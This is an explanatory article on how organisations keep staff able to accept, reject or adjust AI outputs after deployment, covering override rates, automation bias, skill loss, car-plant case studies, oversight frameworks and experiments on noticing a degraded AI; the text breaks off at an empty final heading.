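# How organisations keep staff able to accept, reject or adjust AI decisions after deployment

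## Why human checking has to be maintained after launch

Human oversight of AI means having people watch what an AI system produces and step in when an output is wrong or harmful. Hospitals, banks, factories and public agencies rely on it. Software reads a scan, scores an application or predicts that a machine will fail, and a member of staff decides what to do about it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They judge its effectiveness by whether harms become rarer or less severe, so by that measure adding a human reviewer achieves nothing unless the reviewer catches wrong or harmful outputs.

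A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, and a provider is one that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. When a system goes live, many deployers decide who checks what and then do not revisit the arrangement. But the staff, their workload, the software and the world outside keep changing, so a check that worked in the first month may not work two years later.

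### From output to decision

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) gives the example of a factory pump with sensors that measure its pressure. When the pressure fluctuates too much, software issues an alert (a warning or recommendation that a worker can act on or dismiss). Before anyone opens a repair order, someone has to check whether the pump really might fail and whether replacing it is worth the cost. New systems of this kind often produce false alarms, so a plant that acted on every alert would do a lot of pointless repairs.

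The plant operator can accept the alert, and the repair order goes out, or she can reject it and leave the pump running. She can also adjust it, for example by agreeing to the replacement but moving it to the next planned stop. Herrmann gives a similar example from warehouses, where a person changes the timing or quantity of an order the AI has proposed.

An override is a person's decision to reject an AI output or replace it with another. An adjustment is an override that changes part of the output and keeps the rest. The override rate is the share of outputs shown to staff that they reject or adjust. Decision rights are the organisation's rules on who may accept, reject or adjust an output, and with whose approval.

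The operator might also raise the threshold at which the software issues a warning. If she raises it only for this case and the system then returns to its usual behaviour, Herrmann still counts this as an intervention. Making the new threshold permanent is a reconfiguration, meaning a change to the system or its use after launch. Other reconfigurations include retraining the model, changing its inputs, sending its alerts to different people and withdrawing it.

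Hospitals need both real-time and systemic oversight of AI tools. Gaube and colleagues describe a tool that reads head scans and flags suspected bleeding. In what they call real-time oversight, a radiologist who thinks a flag is wrong changes the report for that patient. In systemic oversight, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many patients. Based on those patterns, a committee can limit the tool to certain groups, or the clinical lead can suspend it and report the problem to the vendor. Without systemic oversight, radiologists would have to correct the same mistake repeatedly.

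### Two opposite errors

People who check AI outputs can trust them too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of this bias, overlooking problems that the system failed to flag and acting on bad advice that it gave. How strong the bias is and how long it lasts seem to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement.

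| | AI output is correct | AI output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Worker follows it | Correct use | Possible automation bias |
| Worker overrides it | Possible algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

Experiments can show a tendency to follow wrong AI advice, which one bad decision cannot establish, because researchers control when the advice is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The researchers had simulated the AI and made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, so these figures do not carry over directly to clinics.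 They do show that expertise alone gives little protection against wrong suggestions.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI advice among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person classified aircraft as friendly or hostile, saw a recommendation, and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of trials and failed to take up correct advice in 45.1%. For cadets, the figures were 3.9% and 44.4%.

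The 45% probably overstates distrust of algorithms, because the measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. The cadets also differed from the public in more than their training, and took the survey three years later. Still, they showed less than half as much automation bias and about the same aversion, so an organisation should not expect that reducing one error will also reduce the other.

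### What an override is worth

An organisation cannot tell from the override rate alone whether its staff are improving an AI's decisions. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 900 right. One team of staff reverses 60 of the 100 errors but also 50 correct decisions, which leaves 900 + 60 − 50 = 910 right. Another team reverses 30 errors and 80 correct decisions, which leaves 850 right, fewer than if nobody had checked. Both teams override the AI 110 times, a rate of 11%.

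The general rule is:

*Net gain = errors reversed − correct outputs reversed*

Overriding adds 10 correct decisions for the team that ends with 910 right and removes 50 for the team that ends with 850. For yes-or-no decisions, overriding therefore helps only if more than half of the overrides are right. Even the better team is only just above half, with 60 of its 110 overrides right.

The same habits can also become harmful when the AI improves. If the AI got 980 of 1,000 decisions right, a team that corrected all 20 errors but still reversed 50 correct decisions would leave the organisation with 30 more errors than the AI alone would have made.

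The rule assumes that all mistakes cost the same, and often they don't. Say the 850 team was overriding recommendations to leave pumps alone, and a breakdown costs ten times as much as an unnecessary replacement. Its 30 good overrides then save 300 units and its 80 bad ones cost 80, so the team is worth having after all. (For an adjustment to a price or a date, the equivalent question is how much closer the change brought the output to the right value.)

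It also assumes that somebody eventually learns whether the AI was right. Once the operator has replaced a pump, she usually can't find out whether it would have failed. Herrmann describes an operator who ignores a warning, with a spare pump ready, to see whether the prediction comes true. A deployer can also plant errors, so that it knows which proposals are wrong. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends slipping in incorrect proposals to test whether reviewers notice them, while blocking the action so that no harm follows. It also lists approval times, edit rates, rejection rates and samples of review quality as evidence that approval is more than a formality.

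### Why a working check stops working

Staff who learned the system's weak spots at launch take that knowledge with them when they leave, and replacing it takes time. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, calculate how much extra checking ability an organisation needs at the start to cover this delay. If it loses 10% of its ability each period, and new training takes four periods to have an effect, it has to start with 1.372 to keep an ability of at least 1 throughout. Three rounds of loss multiply the starting ability by 0.9³, or 0.729, and 1 divided by 0.729 is 1.372. Gan and Gan are describing fading skill, but the same calculation applies to resignations. An organisation that starts with exactly enough trained people will fall short before the first replacements are ready.

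Staff who stay in their roles become less attentive over time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, some of whom checked less once the system had done well a few times. The researchers then gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent, which produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Many had been busy checking in ways that could not have exposed the fault, so a log full of clicks and approvals is weak evidence of oversight.

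Less frequent checking is not always worse, though. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* covers Anthropic's study of its own coding agent, in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual. They may have been focusing on the steps that most needed checking.

Whether skill also fades is more contested. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gathers evidence that continued use of AI weakens the skills needed for oversight, and notes that experts also over-rely on it, especially when working slightly outside their own field. The best-known clinical evidence is an observational study of colonoscopy, cited by Gan and Gan. Doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI detection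 and 22.4% afterwards. Changes in the mix of patients or in effort could explain some of the drop.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for the same loss of skill in Norway and did not find it. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of procedures before AI and 27.2% after, while inexperienced doctors did so in 31.9% before and 36.3% after. Neither change was significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The group was small, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest loss. On this evidence, a deployer ought to test for skill loss rather than assume that it does or does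 not occur.

A better automated checker can leave staff less able to catch errors when it fails. In a numerical illustration by Gan and Gan, a better checker raises error detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works. The organisation then has less reason to pay for staff practice, and when the checker first fails, staff catch 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% at an organisation with the weaker checker. These figures are modelled, not measured, but some industries already guard against this loss of skill. US rules, for example, bar airline pilots from serving on a type of aircraft unless they have made three takeoffs and landings in that type in the previous 90 days.

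Even skilled and attentive staff can have too much work to check properly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and approvals without a comment roughly doubled. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%, so software had taken over part of the checking. These figures don't show whether worse code got through, but they do show that the company's original safeguard had changed.

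A provider's update to the system can remove errors that staff had learned to spot and introduce others, and staff may keep rejecting a type of output that is now reliable. Even without an update, a system can become less accurate than it was in testing because the data or the world has changed, which is known as drift. A new law or contract can also make a previously correct output unacceptable.

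### Five continuing tasks

Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, argues that the organisation as well as the individual has to stay "in the loop", and that the work involved matters "not only at the beginning". Five of the tasks he describes bear directly on overrides:

1. Decision rights. Managers decide who may reject or adjust which outputs and under what conditions, and they allow enough time for a real check.
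2. Training. Staff learn where the system fails and practise judging its outputs, which in some places is also a legal requirement. They need backing as well: Herrmann thinks many employees will dare to reject a maintenance request only if the organisation protects that choice.
3. Records of overrides. Staff note what the system recommended, what they did instead and why. To calculate a net gain, the organisation also has to add what happened afterwards, and it needs the same information for outputs that staff accepted.
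4. Review of recurring overrides. If people keep making the same correction, someone has to find out whether the system is wrong or the people are.
5. Reconfiguration. The organisation changes the system or its use when that review, or a change in markets, laws or working practices, gives it reason to, and tests the result before relying on it.

Suppose operators at the factory reject the same pressure warning twenty times in a month and note that the plant has switched to a thicker liquid. An engineer compares those warnings with what later happened to the pumps, finds that the operators were right, and raises the threshold. Someone now has to tell the operators about the change. Otherwise they will keep dismissing pressure warnings out of habit, including those worth heeding under the new threshold.

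## Case studies of what organisations must coordinate

An operator can reject a warning, but she usually needs other people to change the rules on who may reject warnings, retrain the model or renegotiate the plant's maintenance contracts. The idea that the organisation has to stay "in the loop" goes back to *Keeping the organization in the loop* (Herrmann and Pfeiffer, 2022), which argues that the individual cannot stay there otherwise. A person in the loop can normally step in at some point in an automated process, but managers, personnel staff, technicians and outside suppliers all have to keep doing the work that makes this possible.

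They define keeping the organisation in the loop as a set of management measures and working conventions. These must ensure that people control and supervise the AI, which includes giving workers the permission and competence to do so. The organisation must also use them to decide repeatedly how much of the coordination the AI should take over, such as choosing a repair date or deciding whom to call. The definition includes conventions because a rule from management does not become normal practice by itself. For example, if a plant announces that operators may reject warnings, nothing will change if the foreman criticises the first operator who does so.

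### The two car plants

Both cases come from the German car industry and concern predictive maintenance, in which software analyses sensor data and warns that a machine is likely to fail. One is a chassis division with 1,500 employees. In 2017 researchers interviewed four people who were introducing the warning system there (a plant operator, a master craftsman, a systems specialist and a planner), read the company's planning documents and identified 77 specific challenges. The other is a factory with about 15,000 employees that mainly makes small commercial vehicles. Researchers visited it in 2016 for a study of digital technology in manufacturing, in which predictive maintenance was only one topic. They carried out 28 interviews of about an hour each, several workplace observations, four group discussions and six feedback workshops.

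Neither study set out to examine how organisations keep people in the loop. Herrmann and Pfeiffer went back to the material later, one set collected by business-informatics methods and the other by sociological ones, and sorted the problems into six areas:

- leadership and personnel
- decisions about warnings
- coordination of the maintenance work
- dealings with outside firms
- responses to change
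- further development of the warning system

This is a sensible way to find out what needs coordinating, but it is a weak test of the argument because the idea came from the same material used to support it.

The cases show that the coordination problems are real. At the commercial-vehicle factory, managers decided to control all the robots from headquarters at the same time, which led to numerous technical problems, some expensive. The chassis division left more to its operators. The comparison does not establish that the chassis division's approach works better, because one site had ten times the staff of the other and the researchers asked different questions at each. Nobody measured whether breakdowns became rarer, whether operators dismissed the right warnings or whether any of the practices improved decisions.

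Calling the chassis system AI is also questionable because, according to Herrmann's 2026 chapter on organisational practices, its warnings came from rules that staff had written, and machine learning was a later prospect. This hardly matters for the question of who may dismiss a warning, since the operator faces the same decision either way. But it matters a lot for advice on retraining, because the division had no trained model yet and its staff could only say what they expected to need. The data are also about a decade old and come from a single industry, where an operator often has time to walk over and look at the machine.

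### The four loops

Herrmann and Pfeiffer divide the work around an AI system into four loops, or cycles of work in which people use what they have learned to decide what to do next:

1. Using the AI's output. The operator judges a warning, and may refine it or experiment with it.
2. Customising the AI. Someone changes a threshold, removes bad data or retrains the model.
3. Doing the original task. Staff inspect and repair machines, as they did before there was any AI.
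4. Responding to changes in context. The organisation deals with new suppliers, contracts, laws and technologies.

The loops overlap because every warning could mean that the machine needs maintenance or that the warning system does. An operator who inspects a machine and finds nothing wrong learns something about the software that she could learn only by doing the original task. A technical team that adjusted the system without hearing from her would be missing most of the evidence.

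The main dispute is over how long this work must continue. In *Intervening Interaction*, a conference talk on what appears to be the chassis project, Herrmann and Nierhoff (2018) describe two possible futures. In one, a few experts or machine learning adjust the warning rules during a short introductory phase, and no further adjustment is needed. In the other, the adjusting never stops and needs many experienced people.

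Herrmann and Pfeiffer expect the work to continue, mainly because of changes in context. They accept that using the warnings and carrying out the repairs might become a routine that needs little human support. But suppliers and regulations keep changing, and even a new material that meets the old specification can affect the data from which a model learns. Their forecast is plausible, but the cases can't confirm it. The interviews at the chassis division all took place in one year, so they could not show whether the need for adjustment decreased over time.

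### One warning, from alarm to retraining

Herrmann and Nierhoff give the example of a rule that makes software warn of a possible kink in a coolant tube if the pressure in the tube rises by more than 50%.

In the chassis division, the warning goes to the plant operator, who may dismiss it. According to Herrmann and Nierhoff, she has to judge whether there is a real problem, whether the warning came at the right moment, whether the software correctly estimated how long the repair can wait, and whether it identified the right cause, since the pressure may well have risen for some reason other than a kink.

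Operators have to walk to the machine to check each warning. During testing there were so many false alarms that they collected warnings and dealt with the most urgent first, which in effect adjusted the timing of the rest. If an operator doesn't know enough to decide and there is time, she takes the warning to a coordination meeting. She can also split the response into a temporary repair and a later replacement. Herrmann and Pfeiffer mention a leaking pipe that gets an improvised fix immediately and is replaced a week later together with a larger part of the machine.

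The organisation has to decide which of these things she may do alone, and who she can or must forward a warning to. Herrmann and Pfeiffer add that whoever receives warnings needs enough standing to oppose them, and that a superior, a process manager or the personnel department should check this at least once.

Managers in the chassis division worried instead that staff might manipulate the software to give themselves less maintenance work. They considered letting only a few "key users" postpone tasks, delegate them or change the settings. Operators replied that key users would be too far from the machines. Herrmann and Nierhoff quote a remark that "every robot is its own robot". A workflow described by Herrmann and Pfeiffer partly satisfies both sides. The most experienced operators can propose and test a change, and a key user then approves or rejects it. Dismissing a single warning therefore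 requires different permissions from changing the rule behind it.

Who needs to be told depends on what the operator decides. If she dismisses the warning, the service team and the next shift need to know why. Otherwise, the service team may respond to an alarm that she has already dealt with. If she orders a repair, production planners, the people who hold spare parts and quality assurance also need to know, and possibly the works council (the body that represents employees in German companies) if someone has to come in at the weekend. A warranty or an outside maintenance contract may determine who can do the repair.

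Telling outsiders everything is also risky because, as Herrmann and Pfeiffer point out, a supplier who learns how urgently the plant needs a part may raise the price.

If the employee was wrong, the tube really was kinked and the line may stop. Herrmann and Pfeiffer hold that the organisation must guarantee that no single employee carries the responsibility for such a failure, provided she stayed within a clearly defined "corridor" of permitted actions.

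The main reason to protect the operator is that, without protection, her safest choice is to accept every warning. An unnecessary inspection wastes the plant's time but does her no harm, whereas if she dismisses a warning and the line then stops, everyone will know she dismissed it. Gaube and colleagues likewise warn that when oversight fails, individual overseers can become scapegoats for the faults of designers or the organisation.

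Protection matters even more when an operator deliberately ignores a warning to test whether it is right. At worst, such an experiment shuts down a large part of the plant. Herrmann and Pfeiffer therefore want the organisation to approve these experiments, estimate the possible loss beforehand and accept that it will sometimes have to pay.

They don't say how wide the corridor should be. For the coolant tube, it might let the operator postpone the repair to the next break, or dismiss the warning only after inspecting the tube, as long as she records what she did. This would also partly address the managers' worry about shirking, because it would protect an operator who inspected the tube and misjudged it, but not one who never inspected it.

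A company that makes a promise to its staff still has obligations to other firms. Stopping a line can delay deliveries and lead to contractual penalties. If customers return defective parts, the company has to establish whether the parts manufacturer, the equipment manufacturer or the supplier of the warning system was at fault. To do so, it may have to reconstruct the system's settings from weeks earlier. So besides a record of the operator's decision, the company needs to know which thresholds were in force when she made it.

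**When false alarms lead to a new threshold**

Herrmann and Pfeiffer distinguish between short and long maintenance cycles for the software. Short cycles cover tasks such as changing a threshold or sorting out stray data. In long cycles, developers return to retrain the model on a larger set of documented failures. Herrmann and Nierhoff suggest that, in the short cycle, people try out a new threshold and the software tests whether past correct warnings would still appear.

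Suppose the plant has logged 40 coolant warnings, and inspections found a kink behind 10 of them. Someone proposes raising the threshold from 50% to 70%. Staff replay the log and find that 12 of the 40 warnings would still have appeared, including 9 of the 10 real ones. The higher threshold would have cut false alarms from 30 to 3 but missed one kink. If all other costs are equal, the change is worth making as long as a missed kink costs less than 27 unnecessary inspections.

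The replay works only if operators inspected the tubes after each warning. If they dismissed half the warnings without checking, the plant doesn't know how many tubes had kinks, and the new threshold could look better than it is. Lowering a threshold is harder to check, because the log contains no warnings for pressures below the old one. The plant would need the raw sensor readings and a record of breakdowns that came without warning.

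**When to freeze retraining.** Herrmann and Pfeiffer argue that it can make more sense to freeze a machine-learning system for a period than to retrain it constantly on new data, for technical, economic or liability reasons. They say the organisation has to negotiate the criteria for freezing it.

Liability is the clearest reason for a freeze, since a model that changes every few days is much harder to reconstruct after an accident. A freeze might also help while the plant is replacing one type of tube with another, when the data would mix readings from both. But a frozen model can't adapt if conditions change during the freeze. Herrmann and Pfeiffer don't compare frozen and continuously retrained models, so a deployer has little evidence for deciding how long a freeze should last.

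### Seven influences on oversight

Herrmann's (2025) workshop paper, whose main title is also *Keeping the organization in the loop*, applies these ideas to oversight in general. It lists seven "reciprocal influences", several of which overlap with the five continuing tasks. They are reciprocal because managers' decisions affect how staff work, and how staff interpret and adopt those decisions affects what managers decide next.

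1. Managers set decision rights, and colleagues have to be able to tell whether an intervention is still active or has ended.
2. Team leaders and the personnel department train and back staff, who may renegotiate the rules along the way.
3. People elsewhere who feel the effects of an intervention have to know about it. If the owner of a smart home temporarily changes its AI-based energy management, for example, the maintenance service needs to be aware of the change.
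4. Managers respond to changes in context. A new law, for example, may forbid some interventions and make others urgent.
5. Someone oversees the oversight. This means testing the AI, asking whether past interventions were reasonable and checking that people with a veto have the skill to use it. If staff repeat the same intervention too often, managers should consider reconfiguring the system.
6. Corrections to individual outputs give the technical team reasons to change the system, and each change alters what staff have to look out for.
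7. The work itself may have to change, for instance so that employees make their own decision before they see the AI's.

The claim about repeated interventions is the most useful one here for managing overrides, but also one of the vaguest. Herrmann gives no number for "too often", and it would be hard to set one that suits every system because it depends on how serious each correction is and how risky the reconfiguration is. Correcting a delivery date fifty times a month may be a minor nuisance, while two corrections of the same wrong drug dose would justify an immediate review. Hospitals have measured far more recurring overrides than any of these factory studies.

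Herrmann acknowledges that employees may not want to exercise oversight at all, and he leaves open which kinds of feedback and recognition would motivate them. He also notes that human involvement sometimes gives worse results than letting the AI lead. This second doubt is serious for the whole approach, because an organisation could follow all seven points and end up with well-supported, confident staff who reject correct warnings.

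### Ten ways to organise the work

Herrmann's 2026 chapter describes ten patterns for how organisations might do this coordination. It draws on the chassis division again, but its second case is the customer-service division of a pump manufacturer, where machine learning was already in use.

| Pattern | How people work with the AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled workflow | A warning starts a chain of steps that people approve or question | Routine approval can lead to too much trust |
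| Top-down regulation | Only key users adjust outputs or settings | Key users may lack time and knowledge of the machines |
| Bottom-up improvement | Operators try changes, and a team decides which to keep | Managers may lose track of informal decisions |
| Combination with older software | Staff turn the AI's findings into readable rules | Writing the rules is extra work |
| Shared explanation | Analysts and technicians work out the reasons for an output together | They need time during normal work |
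| Organisational learning | Findings reach other departments, such as pump design | Formal reporting can slow the exchange |
| Communication | Specialists meet to discuss unclear warnings | Many people and shifts need the same information |
| AI as teammate | A team gives the AI a role in its meetings | People may lose control |
| AI as powerful tool | One operator draws her own conclusions from the output | She may find the AI's complexity overwhelming |
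| AI as sparring partner | Staff solve a problem and then compare answers with the AI | Staff must be able, or able to learn, to compete with it |

Herrmann acknowledges that he has not backed these patterns with empirical evidence and that methods for measuring their success are still missing. The last three rows of the table come mainly from other literature. The table is best read as a list of options, and an organisation could combine several of them.

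The design of the controlled workflow depends heavily on how accurate managers assume the warnings are. Some interviewees assumed that nearly every warning would be right. If so, the software can find a repair slot, assign staff and order the parts, while a person approves each step. The pump manufacturer's analysts assumed that false alarms were common, so their workflow let either the sensors or the plant operator report a suspected fault. Staff could then start a repair, reject it, or only prepare for it.

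Preparing is a useful middle course. The plant buys a new coolant tube and stores it next to the machine, but leaves the old one in place until the weekend. The replacement is quick if the warning was right, and if it was wrong, the plant has a spare tube and hasn't stopped production unnecessarily.

The pump manufacturer also made its AI easier to question by turning some of its findings into explicit rules. The machine-learning component flags unusual readings that no existing rule covers. Technicians and data analysts then try to find the cause, and if they succeed, they add a new rule to the company's older, rule-based software. The next time the problem appears, that software can show which rule set off the alarm, so a technician who disagrees can challenge that specific rule. The method fails when nobody can work out the cause or express it as a rule, and it takes staff time even when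 it succeeds.

Not every deployer needs all of this. Herrmann compares the organisational effort on eight dimensions, each with four levels. For improving the AI, the lowest level is waiting for the supplier's next version, and the highest is making improvement a task for the whole company. He hypothesises that an AI tool on one workstation, with few links to other people's work and little need for quality control, takes the least effort. This fits the coolant example, where most of the coordination was needed because many people depended on the operator's decision.

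### From factories to other fields

Herrmann and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Keeping the Organization in the Loop as a General Concept*, compared their framework with published work on AI in medical imaging to see whether it also fits radiology. They found several overlaps and filled some gaps. One addition was attention to workflows as a whole, and another was supervision and quality assurance. Supervision includes organising tests when a new algorithm goes live, regulating changes to algorithms and involving outside experts.

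This makes it less likely that the framework reflects only practices in car plants. But a literature analysis can't show that hospitals do these things, or that patients are better off when they do.

Gaube and colleagues developed the framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* at a 2025 research seminar that brought together computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others. The framework covers real-time oversight of single outputs and systemic oversight of patterns, and adds compliance oversight, in which someone enforces legal and contractual obligations. For example, a hospital compliance officer might use patients' reports to order that a model be retrained.

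| Herrmann and Pfeiffer's loop | Closest part of Gaube and colleagues' framework |
|---|---|
| Using the AI's output | Real-time oversight |
| Customising the AI | Systemic oversight |
| Doing the original task | The task layer, which the overseers watch |
| Responding to changes in context | Compliance oversight, for laws and contracts; systemic oversight, for much of the rest |

The loops and layers match only loosely. The loops describe kinds of work, and one operator may take part in all four. The layers describe oversight roles, so they are more helpful for deciding who has the authority to do what. Herrmann and Pfeiffer pay closer attention to suppliers, materials and costs. Under their approach, a plant would ask about a new coolant before the false alarms began.

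Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on four fields: hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, an AI system scores recordings of job interviews, and its transcripts are less accurate when the sound is poor, especially if English is not the applicant's first language. The hiring manager can ignore an individual applicant's score. A technician compares scores across groups, and compliance officers judge whether the reported problems amount to unfair treatment. Either can stop the scoring altogether.

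Air traffic controllers need more authority to act immediately. In that example, controllers and their supervisors can disable a malfunctioning tool themselves, because aircraft in flight cannot be paused while a technical team investigates. Organisations should therefore base how much front-line staff can switch off partly on how quickly harm could follow. Gaube and colleagues think that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems in which many AI agents interact, and that such systems may need guardrails before deployment.

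The researchers filled in these examples themselves, so the examples illustrate the framework but do not show how it performs in a working organisation. Still, the hiring case revealed a problem relevant to protection from blame. It had two formally designated overseers, and each might have left a problem to the other. Herrmann and Pfeiffer want several parties, rather than one operator, to share the risks of experimenting with a system and modifying it. If applied carelessly, that advice could also lead each party to leave problems to the others.

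An organisation can avoid this by making one person responsible for the decision but bearing the cost of mistakes itself. It names the person who must deal with each coolant warning, gives her the time and authority to inspect the tube, and pays for the stopped line if she inspects the tube and still makes the wrong decision.

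## Laboratory experiments on training and error detection

Having the time and authority to reject a warning is of little use to operators who can't tell that the warnings have become unreliable. Few hospitals or factories would deliberately degrade a working system to test whether staff notice, but researchers can do this in a laboratory. In November 2026, *npj Digital Medicine* published a randomised study of 48 physicians whose AI assistant got steadily worse. Neely (2026) summarises the results in *A human in the loop is not a control*.

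### Noticing that a system has got worse

Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI that was right 90% of the time at first. The researchers then cut its reliability to 60%, to 50% and finally to 0%, and in the last block they also mismatched the audio and visual cues. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

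Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so the physicians could answer correctly only by overriding it, and they must have done so in at least 58% of cases. Even if the 18 who noticed the decline rejected every answer, the other 30 must have rejected about a third. Those 30 were therefore regularly correcting the AI without reporting that it had broken, and their hospital could have detected the failure earlier from a rising override rate.

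The same figures show how much the value of a human check depends on how well the AI is working. In the first block, the AI alone would have scored 90%, and the physicians' involvement reduced the number of correct answers by about 9 per 100. In the last block, it added 58 per 100. If the AI were always in one of these two states and all mistakes were equally serious, it would have to be completely broken about 13% of the time (9 ÷ 67) for the checking to do more good than harm. It would be much more efficient for someone to notice the failure and switch the system off.

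An organisation can learn of a failure even if most users don't report it. If each user independently has a one-in-eight chance of reporting a failure, as in this study, the chance that at least one of 20 users reports it is 1 − 0.875²⁰, or 93%. In practice the chance would be lower, because users with the same training tend to miss the same things. Someone also has to collect the reports and take a single complaint seriously. According to Neely, the researchers recommend organisation-level controls, which can monitor patterns across thousands of decisions.

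The study covered one diagnostic skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the researchers call their results initial evidence. The AI also failed far more abruptly than most systems do. A slow decline would probably be harder to notice, although the mismatched cues may have made the last block unusually confusing.

People probably miss a decline partly because nobody tells them the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an adviser, usually an AI chatbot. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The last conversation measured how far people still relied on it. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation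 followed a consistently helpful chatbot 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without those answers, they followed the helpful one 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, and Jones and colleagues found the two equally persuasive.

Students in a preliminary test got 47% of the questions right, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing between the two options, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the chatbot against. Physicians listening to a heart have more to go on, but people who check AI at work are often in a similar position to these students, because they see a case once and never learn how it turned out. In another of the experiments, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, so staff may not question software as readily as they question a colleague.

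People react to errors they can see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI that drew diagrams and made it fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. The more errors people saw, the less they used it. Many mistakes in a diagram are visible to anyone who looks, but a missed heart murmur isn't. If a system makes mistakes that staff can't see, the deployer has to supply the feedback, for instance by having a mechanic cut open the coolant tubes that operators replaced and report which were kinked.

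### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Herrmann's suggestions included having employees make their own decision before they see the AI's. The aim is to prevent anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees pulls their judgement towards it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and reported which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's answers immediately. The other eight first recorded a provisional diagnosis, which they could revise once the AI's answers appeared.

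Those who judged first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. The comparison is most reliable for findings on which experts seldom disagree:

| Accuracy of the radiologists | Saw the AI's answer immediately | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| When the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Judging first therefore lowered accuracy by 2 points when the AI was right and raised it by 4 when the AI was wrong. If *p* is the share of findings that the AI gets wrong, the two effects balance when 2(1 − *p*) = 4*p*, which gives *p* = 1/3. Below that error rate, judging first lowers overall accuracy, and this AI was wrong on only about 6% of all findings. The threshold is rough, because the samples were small and the differences are within the margin of error. Still, it may explain why a method that reduces automation bias can fail to improve overall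 results.

The radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. The AI therefore had little effect on their decisions, whether its advice was right or wrong. The cadets studied by Kahn and colleagues also answered first, and they often failed to follow correct advice. Judging first seems to make people less likely to accept wrong advice but more likely to reject correct advice.

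Judging first did not take the radiologists any longer, and anchoring was weak for critical findings, where it mattered most. When the AI flagged a non-critical finding, 76% of those who saw the flag from the start reported the finding, compared with 65% of those who judged first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%.

Other studies found different effects of the order. Fogliato and colleagues cite three experiments. Judging first slightly improved predictions in one, made no difference in an earlier one of their own, and reduced reliance on wrong advice in one by Buçinca and colleagues. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which even physicians deferred more to a language model when they saw its explanation before forming their own view.

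In the heart-sound study, physicians who judged first did no better overall. The X-ray study suggests they should have done better in the last block, where the AI was always wrong, but they scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Perhaps judging first only helps if the first judgement is good. The radiologists had a median of nine years' experience and were looking at ordinary X-rays, whereas many of the physicians were trainees and the sound didn't match the picture. People who see an AI answer that doesn't fit may also listen again more carefully than people who have already committed to an answer. These are guesses, and with so few participants some of the gap could be chance.

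Other ways to force reflection include showing the AI's answer only on request or making it load slowly. Fogliato and colleagues report that these methods improved performance and reduced reliance on AI, but people took longer to decide, which is a serious drawback for staff who already have too much to check.

The task also matters. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared ways of presenting AI predictions. On questions from the US law school admission test, written explanations by a language model were best at helping people both accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones. On visual pattern puzzles, people recovered from wrong predictions least often with this kind of explanation and most often when shown the AI's probabilities, though those differences were not statistically significant. A written argument is easier to check against a written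 question than against a picture.

Requiring staff to judge a case before they see the AI's decision may make most sense when a system is new or when staff have reason to doubt it. Later, the deployer could keep the practice for a random tenth of cases. Because these judgements don't depend on the AI, a rise in disagreement between staff and AI would mean that the staff, the AI or the cases have changed.

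### When people improve on the AI

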